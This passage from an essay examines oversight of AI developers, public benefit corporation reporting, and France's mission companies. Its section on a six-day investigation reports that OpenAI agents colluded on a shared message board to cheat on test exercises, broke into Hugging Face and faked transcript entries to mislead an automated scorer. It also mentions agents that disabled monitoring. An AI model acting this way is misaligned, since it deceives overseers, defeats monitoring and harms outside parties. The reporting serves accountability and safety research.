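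The case makes the first mission report harder to write. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta cites OpenAI's October disclosure about agents that disabled monitoring and a research report it published a month later on the difficulty of supervising more capable models. The attorney general of Kansas, one of the eight states that sued in October, relies on a "torrent" of incidents that OpenAI had "recently admitted", according to Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI*. The company's lawyers will read any draft with an eye to how its disclosures have been used, and are likely to advise against volunteering anything new.

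Reassuring statements in the report would also carry legal risk. Much of California's case is that OpenAI's public promises about monitoring and secure test environments were misleading. A mission report that repeated those promises could be used as further evidence, because the unfair competition law would apply to it as much as to a blog post. The report with the least legal risk would be a short one about grants and scientific results, which paragraph 17 would allow.

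OpenAI has accepted some outside scrutiny. On the day Bonta sued, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot in which four groups will assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. The lawsuit may reveal more about the past year than either the pilot or the mission report. If it survives OpenAI's first objections, the state can demand the records behind the figure of 80, along with whatever the safety committee received in May and June. Readers could compare any records made public with the first mission report, if there is one by then, and see what OpenAI left out.

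## Outside assessors and audit laws for AI safety claims

AI companies accept a lot of outside checking that PBC law does not require. Nearly all of it concerns the safety of their models, and no US state will require it before 2028. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* and committed the company to admitting embedded assessors with employee-level access. Sam Altman pledged on September 12 that OpenAI would do the same.

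Anthropic's earlier reviewers had a narrower job. They read a section of a Risk Report and judged its argument, as METR did in October for the section on misaligned models in high-stakes settings. Such a review can improve what the company writes. METR (2026) updated its review of the February report to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make. But these reviewers start from what the company chose to write, while an assessor inside the company can look for problems that nobody has written up.

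### Four groups with four different tasks

OpenAI began its pilot on November 16 and agreed a separate scope with each of the four groups. Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes the terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive people, has the most precise task. Six of its staff will spend four months on four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their overseers, that demanding tests do not bring out such behavior, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt. Evidence could disprove any of these claims, so they would be far better criteria for assurance than a charter purpose.

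METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for success. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that this is narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed. METR and OpenAI have not yet agreed on the scope of a second assessment, which would examine OpenAI's monitoring.

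Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks judging the quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behavior. It plans to return for about eight weeks in early 2027, when OpenAI intends to show it how test results affect release decisions. With that information, an assessor could discover a case like the hypothetical ninth model, which was released to customers despite failing its tests.

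Goodfire, which calls itself a public benefit corporation, will study the inner workings of models during training. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. An accountant would probably classify it as advice rather than assurance.

### Access

OpenAI promises the assessors some of the resources its own researchers use, such as source code, training data and unreleased models. This access falls well short of what Altman pledged. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal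 Slack messages, where staff discuss their work.

OpenAI also chooses whom the assessors may interview. Apollo can suggest names, but if an employee not on the approved list approaches its team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An unlisted engineer who thought managers had ignored a warning therefore could not discuss it with Apollo without OpenAI's involvement. OpenAI answers that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

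Under the accountants' standard, the company must confirm in writing that it has handed over everything relevant. Under the pilot's looser terms, OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, but it has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavorable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. As a different protection, Transluce will publicly report what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions, which readers of an ordinary assurance report don't usually see.

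Mowshowitz reports that three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed regard the pilot as a retreat from Altman's pledge. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching outside assessors haggle over small improvements in access. He asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" All three have a grievance against OpenAI, but the published terms support their view on this point.

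### Disputes, conflicts of interest and money

When Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, Transluce first raises the issue with its contact at the company, then with executives and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation. It may also take concerns directly to the committee. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, does not sit on the company's board, but every stage of this process is inside OpenAI's structure.

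OpenAI's protocols provide for conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which are waits before someone may move to a new job or role. A cooling-off period can keep an assessor from taking secrets to a rival, which Reuters reports is a worry among AI companies, or from going easy on a future employer. OpenAI also approves each member of Transluce's team and may screen them for conflicts. Accountants answer to their profession for conflicts of interest, whereas a company that vets its own assessors' independence has an incentive to reject assessors it finds inconvenient.

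Goodfire has the most visible conflict of interest. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying it for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the idea down. The refusal is a good sign that Goodfire wants to stay separate, but an accounting firm would struggle to appear independent of a client that had just tried to buy it.

Financial dependence on the company is less of a problem than in an ordinary audit, where the client pays the fee. Transluce is taking no payment for the pilot, though OpenAI covers its computing costs and supplies equipment and desks. METR's standard policy is also to refuse payment for independent assessments, but it accepts free use of the company's models.

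### Who can block a finding

The published terms don't let OpenAI veto a conclusion outright, but they let it keep much of the evidence from the public. Apollo must accept redactions of confidential material, including evidence behind its conclusions, although OpenAI cannot demand a redaction simply because a finding is unflattering. Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee says in conversation only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it by other means. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so.

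The most serious restriction is in Transluce's agreement, which lets it examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally but bars it from publishing any results about such models. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was internal. If Transluce found another internal model deceiving its overseers, the Safety and Security Committee would read about it in the unredacted report, but the public would not be told.

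OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before anyone publishes them, and included this in a set of principles for outside assessors in September (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Security researchers commonly accept such delays because attackers can exploit a published flaw until someone repairs it. The case for delay is much weaker when the finding is that managers ignored a test result.

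Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say on so much of what it covers. The magazine's parent organization has sued OpenAI, but the pilot's terms support most of the criticism. The pilot's best defense is that the assessors may describe these limits publicly, and that Transluce has promised to record its working conditions under AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. AEF-1 is a standard for the assessment, so it helps readers decide how much to trust the result, but it sets no standard for OpenAI's conduct.

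### Six days inside OpenAI

Outsiders had already published adverse findings about OpenAI under similar restrictions. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) described agents that had learned to work together against the people testing them.

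OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart while they attempted hacking exercises, some of which were accidentally impossible. About 1,200 of them found a shared message board and used it to look for ways to cheat, and about 700 joined an attack that broke into Hugging Face. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the automated scorer worked. They wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts, the logs of what they had done, so they researched how to falsify the transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked entries, all of them small experiments. This matters because any future auditor of an AI company will probably rely on the same kind of log.

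On their first visit, planned for two days, the researchers had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. They told the company what was missing, and it invited them back twice. By the third visit they had 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. To test whether the set was complete, they took 100 random messages and tried to trace each to the transcript of the agent that wrote it. They concluded that the set covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity. A practitioner giving reasonable assurance would run a similar test on a list of released models.

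Their other evidence was weaker. They could not query the main model, which OpenAI had locked away after the attack. The transcripts were so long that the researchers had to rely on AI agents to read them. Those agents produced over a thousand pages of analysis, with errors that the researchers sometimes took a while to notice. Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' work was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". People could not have read the transcripts in six days, so a company with thousands of agents may be hard to audit without using AI to read the transcripts.

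OpenAI set the period under investigation and agreed on seven questions, including one it had asked the researchers to add. The questions covered what the agents did and why. The researchers did not examine whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, how it had handled earlier incidents, or whether its planned repairs would work. They therefore had little to say about the conduct of managers, which a benefit report would need to cover. They had not seen OpenAI's own technical report and did not check it.

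The researchers examined the events directly, so they did not depend on what OpenAI chose to write about. This is the main reason they could publish so many unflattering findings, but it also left OpenAI's own account unverified. In an ordinary assurance engagement, the practitioner would instead have tested whether OpenAI's report was fairly stated.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information. For example, the researchers' private report quoted the agents' raw reasoning more than 100 times, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30 such quotations, so the researchers paraphrased others. In return, they could state at the top of the report whether any redaction they had been unable to describe was important to their conclusions, and they stated that none was.

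Wijk and colleagues took no fee, but used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's services for free. They worried more about METR's dependence on good relations with AI companies, since a harsh report might discourage companies from calling in outsiders again. They admit that this concern affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, but stand by their conclusions. The wish to be invited back is a subtler threat to independence than the fees and shareholdings that accountants' rules address.

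During the same weeks, METR and Redwood were testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents, on much worse terms. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the reviewers found several new weaknesses, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions. OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary in October, and the reviewers could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness affecting the safeguards in use, but the reviewers had not verified the repairs. Someone who knew only that METR had checked OpenAI that summer could not have told which terms applied.

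According to The Decoder, METR has said that a thorough investigation would need to include running every model involved, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar behavior. The August investigation included the interviews and most of the transcripts.

### Illinois makes an audit compulsory

California and New York already require large AI developers to publish their safety procedures. Illinois went further with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) describes it as the first state law to make such developers hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the act takes effect on January 1, 2027, the audit requirement starts a year later, and the act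 applies to companies that develop the most advanced models and earned more than $500 million in the preceding year. Anthropic and OpenAI both earn far more than that.

Lawyers describe the audit in two ways. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* refers to safety audits of AI models, and DLA Piper (2026) refers to audits of models. Latham & Watkins, like Levi and colleagues, more precisely describes an audit of the developer's *compliance*. An auditor could find that a company had followed every procedure the act requires and still have no opinion on whether its newest model was safe.

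The auditor will judge the company against standards that are, in large part, the company's own. The act requires each developer to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* lists the subjects the framework must address, including cybersecurity, internal governance, outside evaluations and the risks of using models inside the company. The auditor could be sure of catching the ninth model only if the developer's framework forbade releasing a model that fails its tests. Developers have much the same freedom to set these standards as a Delaware board has to choose its objectives, though the Illinois act does fix the subjects they must cover.

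OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026 to comply with California's law and a European code, shows how this freedom can work. Not For Private Gain calls it a watered-down version of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's older safety policy. The older policy commits the company to working with outside testers, whereas the new one says only that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" from them. The new framework also mostly covers models released to customers, although the agents that attacked Hugging Face were part of an internal test. Unless OpenAI strengthens the new framework before 2028, an Illinois auditor may end up applying the weaker document, subject to the act's own requirements.

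Only the Illinois attorney general can enforce the act. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A developer that just met the revenue threshold would bring in $3 million in a little over two days. A published finding of non-compliance would probably hurt a developer more than the fine, since customers, investors and other regulators could use it.

### California's bills and the White House accord

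Two California bills took other approaches. AB 1405, which Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced in 2025, would have required AI auditors to enroll with a state agency, which would also take complaints about them. It would not have required any company to have an audit, but it addressed a gap in the Illinois approach, since a compulsory audit does little good if anyone can call themselves an auditor. SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney proposed it in 2025, would have had the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers. Certification would have helped developers defend themselves in lawsuits over harm, giving them a reason to volunteer but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier. When Illinois acted in July 2026, Latham & Watkins found nothing in California law comparable to the Illinois audit.

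On September 29, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). Trump described it as "morally binding", but it is voluntary and unenforceable in court. OpenAI says its pilot supports its commitments under the accord to independent assessments of its safety controls, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Mowshowitz finds that plausible, but notes that OpenAI did not mention the stronger pledge Altman made 17 days before the signing.

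| | What outsiders examine | Who examines it | Yardstick | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | A large developer's compliance with the act, every year from 2028 | An independent third party that the developer hires | The act and the developer's own published framework | Audit results, under the act's publication rules |
| California AB 1405 (2025 bill) | AI systems, where an audit takes place | Auditors enrolled with the state | Not fixed by the bill, which regulates the auditors | Information about enrolled auditors |
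| California SB 813 (2025 bill) | Developers that volunteer | Private bodies approved by the state | The certifying body's standards | Whether a developer holds a certificate |
| White House accord | Internal controls | An external auditor | The controls that the company has adopted | What the company or its assessors publish |

### The company's purpose goes unchecked

All of these arrangements deal with how dangerous the models are and how well the company controls them. Safety is an important part of what Anthropic and OpenAI promise, but each has made a broader commitment to benefit humanity. No assessor in the pilot will look at how ChatGPT affects teenagers, who loses work because of OpenAI's products, or who shares in the wealth those products create. Mowshowitz adds that none of the four groups will even check whether OpenAI follows its own safety policies.

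METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* comes closest to assessing a whole company. METR assessed the participating companies rather than individual models, using private information about their most capable internal models and how they used and monitored AI. It intends to repeat the assessment periodically, as companies do with benefit reports. But the report was still about risk, and the participants approved which non-public facts could appear.

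An outside assessor could check specific claims in a benefit report without any new law. If OpenAI wrote in its first mission report that no model had tried to subvert its overseers during internal use, Apollo's work might show whether that was true. Before an assessor could check the rest of the report, the board would have to define progress toward the mission, and so far no assessor has the job of making the board define it.

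The Illinois audit could also make benefit reports easier to misread. Anthropic owes its stockholders a benefit statement by November 2028, and it may have had its first audit under the act by then. The board could truthfully write that an independent auditor had found that the company complied with a safety law. Stockholders would need to know that the auditor had examined the company's procedures for catastrophic risk, not the benefit statement itself.

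## What other US benefit corporations have published

Maryland passed the first benefit corporation law in 2010, so companies outside AI have had well over a decade to learn to write benefit reports. Most of those that researchers have checked published none. Reports seem to be common only where a state enforces the reporting requirement, as Minnesota does, or where a company was already interested in reporting on its social record.

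### Murray's search in 2014

Supporters of the model law claim that benefit corporations are more transparent than other companies. To test this, Murray looked in July 2014 for a report from every benefit corporation formed by the end of 2012 in California, Hawaii, New York or Virginia. By then, even a company formed in December 2012 would normally have finished a full financial year and passed the deadline for reporting on it. These four were the only states that both had a law in force before 2012 and gave out formation dates for free.

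Murray found 123 such companies, of which 23 had dissolved, merged or become inactive. Of the 100 that remained, 76 had websites, and he went through them page by page. He tried to reach the other 24 by email or LinkedIn, since the law entitles anyone to a copy from a company without a website. He sent these messages within one week because the field is small, and a company that heard about the study from others might have hurriedly written a report.

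Murray had expected between 30% and 60% of the companies to comply. Only eight did.

| State | Companies formed by end of 2012 | Still active in 2014 | Active with a website | Reports found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 81 | 72 | 56 | 5 |
| Hawaii | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| New York | 18 | 16 | 13 | 3 |
| Virginia | 20 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 123 | 100 | 76 | 8 |

Of the 24 companies without a website, two admitted they had no report and 22 never replied. Some of those 22 may have existed only on paper, but excluding all 22 raises the rate only to about 10%. The manager of a company called Farm from a Box told Murray that it had not written a report because it was still in "pilot mode without revenue". The law has no exception for companies without revenue, which she apparently did not know.

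Murray may have overlooked a few reports, though he points out that a customer would have struggled to find them too. His method could not detect a report that a company had sent to its shareholders but never posted. Not posting it would still break the law, but it is a lesser failure than writing no report. Eight reports are too few to support conclusions about what benefit reports contain. Seven of the eight companies used B Lab's standard, and the eighth appears to be Nella Terra Cellars, whose 2013 report named "John Franco" as its standard.

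Murray suggests three causes for the missing reports. The first is ignorance. A business law textbook of the time wrongly stated that benefit corporations must be certified, and Etsy confused benefit corporations with certified B Corps when it became a certified B Corp in 2012. The second is size, since larger companies such as Patagonia and Greyston Bakery did produce reports. The third is that none of the four states required companies to file the report or set a specific penalty for failing to write one.

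Some companies may not have known that they were benefit corporations. NH Business Review's *B Corp's paperwork puzzle* reported that, two years after New Hampshire's law took effect in 2015, confusing state forms had led businesses to register as benefit corporations by accident. Such companies lower the compliance rate if they publish no report, even though they aren't hiding anything. Under New Hampshire's law, a company can be dissolved for failing to report, but an assistant secretary of state said that the secretary of state's office sends a warning only after a company has missed two reports.

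### Later counts

Kathleen and Ralph Wilburn's *Benefit Corporations* (2019) checked the websites of 1,530 companies, over twelve times Murray's sample, using names from B Lab and the state of Minnesota. Most of the companies had published no report, and many had no website. The companies with excellent reports had either focused on social responsibility before they became benefit corporations or held B Lab's certification, so the legal duty may have had little to do with the quality of their reports.

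The Wilburns' result is weaker evidence of lawbreaking than Murray's, because B Lab's list probably included Delaware companies, which are allowed to keep their statements private. A company with no report on its website was therefore not necessarily breaking the law, but the public still could not find out there what it had done.

Nobody knows how many companies owe a report. For *The State of Social Enterprise and the Law, 2025–2026*, the Grunin Center at New York University's law school could count benefit corporations from public records in only 13 jurisdictions. It found close to 7,000, including 3,057 in Colorado and 2,170 in New York. That total overstates the number of working businesses, because only about 1,000 of Colorado's were in good standing in April 2026. Excluding the rest of Colorado's would bring the total below 5,000.

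The tally has no figures for California, which supplied most of Murray's sample, or for Delaware, which the center expects to be one of the main states for benefit corporations. The center could not find a comprehensive public list for Delaware. Researchers repeating Murray's study there would have to find the companies themselves and would have no right to see their statements.

The center sees an "accountability gap" for smaller companies. The attorneys general of California and Delaware have limited staff, and they took an interest in OpenAI at least partly because of its size and visibility. A small company that drifts from its purpose is unlikely to attract their attention, and without strong reporting rules, outside groups lack the information to hold it to that purpose themselves. The center recommends that states publish searchable, regularly updated lists of benefit corporations,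 which would at least let people work out which reports are missing.

### Minnesota, where the reports exist

Murray predicted in 2015 that states would see far higher compliance if they required filing and set a serious penalty. Minnesota does both, and the evidence suggests he was right. In *Case Studies in Industry Self-Regulation* (Connor, 2023), the director of the Center for Industry Self-Regulation calls Minnesota the only state that effectively enforces the duty to report.

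Minnesota has general benefit corporations, which promise to benefit society as a whole, and specific benefit corporations, which name a narrower purpose. *Minnesota Statutes 2024* (Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, 2024) requires general benefit corporations to report much of the same information as the model law does, including whatever hindered their efforts.

The state then puts the reports online. The Minnesota Secretary of State's *Public Benefit Corporation Annual Reports 2025* (2025) lists the companies that reported on their 2024 activities and links to each report. The list includes the bicycle distributor Quality Bicycle Products, Software For Good and the maker of Lovejoy's Bloody Mary Mix. Lovejoy's also appears on the 2023 list, which gives it a longer public record of benefit reports than any AI developer.

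The 2023 list marks several companies with the word "Reinstatement", which suggests they had lost their benefit status and filed to regain it. Murray worried that companies tired of the status would use Minnesota's penalty as a way out. Some may have done so, but for these companies the penalty seems to have served as a reminder to file.

Minnesota's archive allowed David Lucas, a professor at Syracuse University, to examine all the reports that the state's benefit corporations filed between 2016 and 2022. According to Connor, Lucas used text-analysis software and found that companies certified by B Lab wrote the most extensive reports, followed by companies that mentioned B Lab without being certified, and then the rest. Lucas concluded that private bodies such as B Lab do much to make the legal duty work. Connor welcomes this conclusion, but he has an interest in it being true because his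 center is part of an organization that runs industry self-regulation programs.

*Mandatory ambiguity* (2026), published in the *Journal of Business Research* in July, measures the length and quality of Minnesota's benefit reports up to 2024. The researchers devised a scale with five dimensions of quality, then had a large language model rate every report using a set of scoring rules. They found that B Lab certification improves reports on both measures.

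One plausible reason is that B Lab asks a company for information on many subjects, so a certified company has already gathered much of the material for its benefit report. Companies with more to report may also be more likely to seek certification, as the Wilburns' findings would suggest. Either way, state reporting requirements like Minnesota's and private certification seem to work better together.

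A report can be long and of high quality in this sense without being candid. A model that reads only the report can assess whether it is specific and complete on its own terms, but it cannot detect a lawsuit or a worker's injury that the company left out. A company that carefully concealed a bad year could therefore score as well as one that had a good year.

### Who reads the Delaware statements

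In Delaware, only stockholders are guaranteed to receive a PBC's benefit report. Most studies of these stockholders concern venture capital funds, which buy stakes in young companies hoping to sell them at a large profit. *The Future or Fancy?* (Dorff, Hicks and Solomon, 2020) identified 295 Delaware PBCs that received early-stage investment totaling more than $2.5 billion between 2013 and 2019. The money came largely from the usual sources, including traditional venture capital firms that must seek a profit for their own investors.

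Dorff and colleagues think investors of this kind tolerate a public purpose and treat PBC status as a secondary factor when deciding whether to invest. Such investors have little reason to press for a frank benefit report, and they usually get the financial information they care about through other channels. A board is therefore unlikely to receive complaints from them about a bland two-page report.

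The study also found that investment in PBCs was concentrated in consumer-facing businesses, which received more money on average than other PBCs. This could mean that investors value the PBC label because it appeals to shoppers. If so, the benefit report is partly an advertisement, and investors would not want it to contain bad news. Dorff and colleagues raise this possibility but also consider other explanations, and the investment figures alone cannot show which is right.

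### What listed companies promise

A stock exchange listing lets anyone buy a share and become entitled to the company's benefit statement. But when Dammann summarized his research for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance in 2024, every listed PBC was a Delaware company. State law therefore did not require the country's best-known benefit corporations to publish a report or use an outside standard.

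What a benefit report can reveal depends on the purpose in the company's charter. *The “Value” of a Public Benefit Corporation* (Fisch and Solomon, 2021) examined the purposes of the most economically significant PBCs and concluded that most were "too vague and aspirational to be legally significant", or even to help anyone judge whether managers were keeping to the mission. Only four PBCs were publicly traded at the time: the education company Laureate, the insurer Lemonade, the egg producer Vital Farms and Veeva, which makes software for drug companies.

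Veeva's purpose is to help make the industries it serves more productive and to create high-quality jobs where it operates. Any useful business software makes its buyers more productive, so Veeva could report ordinary sales growth as progress toward the first goal. The second goal is easier to test, because layoffs would count against it. Lemonade promises insurance with charitable giving as a core feature. Donations are easy to count, and readers would notice if they fell. But that promise doesn't cover whether Lemonade pays claims fairly, which would fall under the separate duty in section 366 to report on the people the company materially affects.

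A broad purpose can do little to constrain a company's decisions. The Grunin Center compares how Anthropic and OpenAI responded in early 2026 to similar contracts that would have given the Pentagon wide discretion over how it used their models. Anthropic refused because it wanted protections against mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI signed, with added limits of its own, and said that a good future requires close cooperation between AI companies and government. Both companies' purpose is to benefit humanity, so each could report its decision as a success.

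Fisch and Solomon argue that stockholders keep the real power in a PBC because they elect the board and can sell their shares, so a social commitment lasts only as long as they want it to. Their example is Etsy, which went public as a certified B Corp and intended to become a PBC. After it missed its earnings targets, activist investors (who buy shares to force changes) pushed it to give up both the certification and the plan to become a PBC. Voluntary reporting depends on stockholder support in the same way. To strengthen these commitments, Fisch and Solomon suggest requiring PBCs to name a purpose specific enough to assess.

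Dammann (2024), in *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations*, is more hopeful. He compared the charters of all 19 PBCs that had ever traded publicly, apart from those that listed by merging with a shell company, with the charters of similar ordinary companies. His aim was to see whether PBCs used their charters to strengthen commitments that Delaware's default rules leave weak. A charter can, for example, make it harder to abandon the public purpose or protect the board from stockholder pressure.

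Some charters contained several such provisions, some contained none, and most fell in between. Some companies also sought outside signals of commitment, such as B Lab's certification. Dammann found that PBCs whose law firms had more relevant experience were more likely to adopt the stronger provisions. He infers that some weak charters may reflect inexperience rather than a plan to avoid obligations, and advises lawmakers against tightening the rules too soon.

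The inference is reasonable, but a company that wants a strong charter may look for a law firm that knows how to write one, so hiring an experienced firm could be a result of commitment as well as a cause. Dammann also studied how firmly companies bind themselves to their purposes, not how honestly they report on them, so a company that cannot drop its purpose could still describe its progress in flattering terms.

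### How securities law affects a benefit report

Delaware law does not require a listed PBC to have its benefit report checked, so the risk of a lawsuit is the closest substitute. The main anti-fraud rule in US securities law, Rule 10b-5, forbids false or misleading statements of material fact, meaning facts a reasonable investor would consider important, in connection with buying or selling shares. The rule is not limited to documents filed with the SEC, so it can cover a benefit report on a company's website if investors could be expected to rely on it. Investors who sue must show that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about it, and that they lost money as a result.

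Suppose a publicly traded egg company buys from 300 farms and charges extra because its hens live outdoors. Its inspectors find that 20 farms keep the birds inside. If the company writes in its benefit report that every farm meets its standard, it takes a serious legal risk. Customers pay more because of that claim, so investors would care whether it was true. If a journalist exposed the 20 farms and the share price fell, stockholders could cite a specific false statement, the inspection records and their losses.

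The company's lawyers would therefore ask for the inspection records before approving the figure, even if they had never heard of the assurance standards. Reporting accurately that 280 of 300 farms passed would be safe from a fraud claim and would disclose a true adverse finding. Securities law can make a benefit report more accurate in this way.

But the lawyers could also suggest deleting the number. Courts usually dismiss claims over vague, upbeat statements, which they call puffery, because no reasonable investor would rely on them. "We care deeply about our hens" is almost impossible to sue over. The company could also leave out the inspections. In *Macquarie v. Moab*, the Supreme Court ruled unanimously in 2024 that pure silence does not violate the part of Rule 10b-5 on misleading statements, even when another rule required the company to speak. An omission violates that part only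 if it makes something the company did say misleading.

The company would then be safer saying nothing about the 20 farms than describing them frankly, provided it says nothing else about how its hens live. That condition is hard to meet for a company whose whole brand depends on outdoor hens, but much easier when the harm is unrelated to the brand, such as injuries in a packing plant.

Since 1995, US law has given listed companies a safe harbor for forward-looking statements that come with meaningful warnings, except in an initial public offering. A company therefore takes little legal risk by writing "We aim for all our farms to pass by 2030," but a claim that "290 of our farms passed this year" must be correct. This gives a cautious company a reason to fill its report with plans and keep its account of past performance short.

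Section 366 would require the company to report facts about the inspections only if the board had made them an objective. A board that expected problems could instead set objectives for the number of hens or its gifts to animal charities.

Which way the pressure works in practice probably depends on what the company has published before. If it reported last year that all 300 farms passed, readers would notice if the figure were missing this year, and leaving the old claim on its website could mislead them. A company that has never published a figure doesn't have these problems.

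Securities law also protects investors, not the other people a company's claims affect. A claim that matters greatly to workers or neighbors may be too small to affect the share price, and stockholders cannot sue over a claim that is not material. The threat of a lawsuit is strongest where the public benefit is what sells the product, as it is for many of the consumer businesses in Dorff and colleagues' study. Their specific claims may therefore be more reliable than those of a company selling software to other businesses.

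### Marketing or a young practice

One reading the record supports is that benefit reports are marketing. Critics of benefit corporations have long predicted this, and it is consistent with the money flowing to consumer brands and with stated purposes too vague for a company to fail to meet. Lucas, who is sympathetic to benefit corporations, told Connor that without outside certification the status could easily become "meaningless virtue signaling" and effectively false advertising.

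On the second reading, companies and their advisers are still learning, and nobody has forced them to improve. The companies Murray studied were tiny and new, some of those in New Hampshire had registered by mistake, and Dammann's evidence on law firms suggests that practice improves with experience. Reporting could also do some good even if no outsider read the reports. *A Strong First Step* (2026), which draws on Dorff's book about PBCs, says that companies that take the duty seriously get a yearly chance to reflect on and improve their decisions. Murray makes a similar point about boards, which may have to discuss workers and communities because they know they must write about them.

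Inexperience has become a less convincing explanation for missing reports. In 2015 Murray was confident that compliance was rising, partly because he had been talking about his results, but four years later the Wilburns found that most companies had still published nothing. Enforcement explains reporting rates better than inexperience does. Minnesota's benefit corporations are mostly small businesses, much like those Murray studied, yet enough of them file for researchers to analyze nine years of reports.

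Enforcement does not refute the marketing reading, because it has been used only to make companies file. Minnesota revokes the status of a company that submits no report, but a company can keep its status by submitting one page that only praises itself. The mandated disclosure literature that Murray reviews gives a reason to expect this. The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that mandatory disclosure works only if lawmakers, companies and readers all do difficult jobs well, which rarely happens. For benefit reports, lawmakers set vague requirements and most companies wrote no report, so readers have had little to read.

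Researchers could test whether benefit reports serve as marketing by comparing them with other records. Minnesota's archive lists the company and year for each report, so researchers could look up the same companies in court files, workplace-safety citations and mass-layoff notices, and count how many of the problems the reports mention. The published studies have instead measured whether reports exist, how long they are and how well they are written.

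Patagonia would be a good place to start outside Minnesota. California law requires it to publish an annual benefit report, and it is already public that in 2024 the company told customer-service workers to relocate or leave. If that year's report describes the ultimatum, readers could see how Patagonia reconciles it with the promise to workers in its articles. If the report omits it, that would be evidence that benefit reports are marketing, even at a company that has more experience with them than almost any other.

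## France: mission companies whose reports must be verified

Minnesota only requires its benefit corporations to file their reports, whereas France also requires an outside check. Under the Pacte law of 2019, a company that calls itself a *société à mission* (mission company) must have an accredited outside verifier judge, at least every two years, whether it has respected its social and environmental objectives, and must publish the verifier's opinion on its website. No US state gives the public a comparable judgment on a PBC's purpose. But in the largest study of these opinions, most French mission companies had not posted one. A verifier can also pass a company that missed its targets.

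### Purpose and objectives

A French company becomes a mission company by changing its articles of association. Carenews' *Sociétés à mission* (2026) lists what the articles must contain: a *raison d'être*, meaning the principles the company adopts and will commit resources to; one or more social and environmental objectives; and the arrangements for a committee to monitor them.

A French mission company's objectives are better protected than those of a Delaware public benefit corporation because they are in its articles, which it needs a shareholder vote to change. In Delaware, section 366 leaves the objectives to the board, which can replace them at any time. But the objectives in French articles are usually broad, and the company sets more detailed targets beneath them that it can revise more easily. KPMG's *Panorama des Sociétés à Mission* (2023), a study of 50 early mission companies,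 found that they had about four objectives in their articles and an average of two operational objectives under each.

Nobody judges whether the objectives are worth pursuing. The court registrar checks only that the articles state a purpose and at least one objective, according to La Machine à sens, a consultancy and newsletter devoted to mission companies. It analyzed 50 missions and found that some were vague and others described the company's existing business without committing it to anything.

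### The mission committee's annual report

In France, a mission committee writes the counterpart of a benefit report. The committee must include at least one employee and be separate from the company's governing bodies. A company with fewer than 50 employees may appoint a single mission officer instead. According to the lawyers Yang Paya and Ziane (2021), the committee can demand any document it needs and make any check it considers necessary. Its report goes to the shareholders' annual meeting with the management report. Yang Paya and Ziane conclude that outsiders may obtain the committee's report even if the company never publicizes it.

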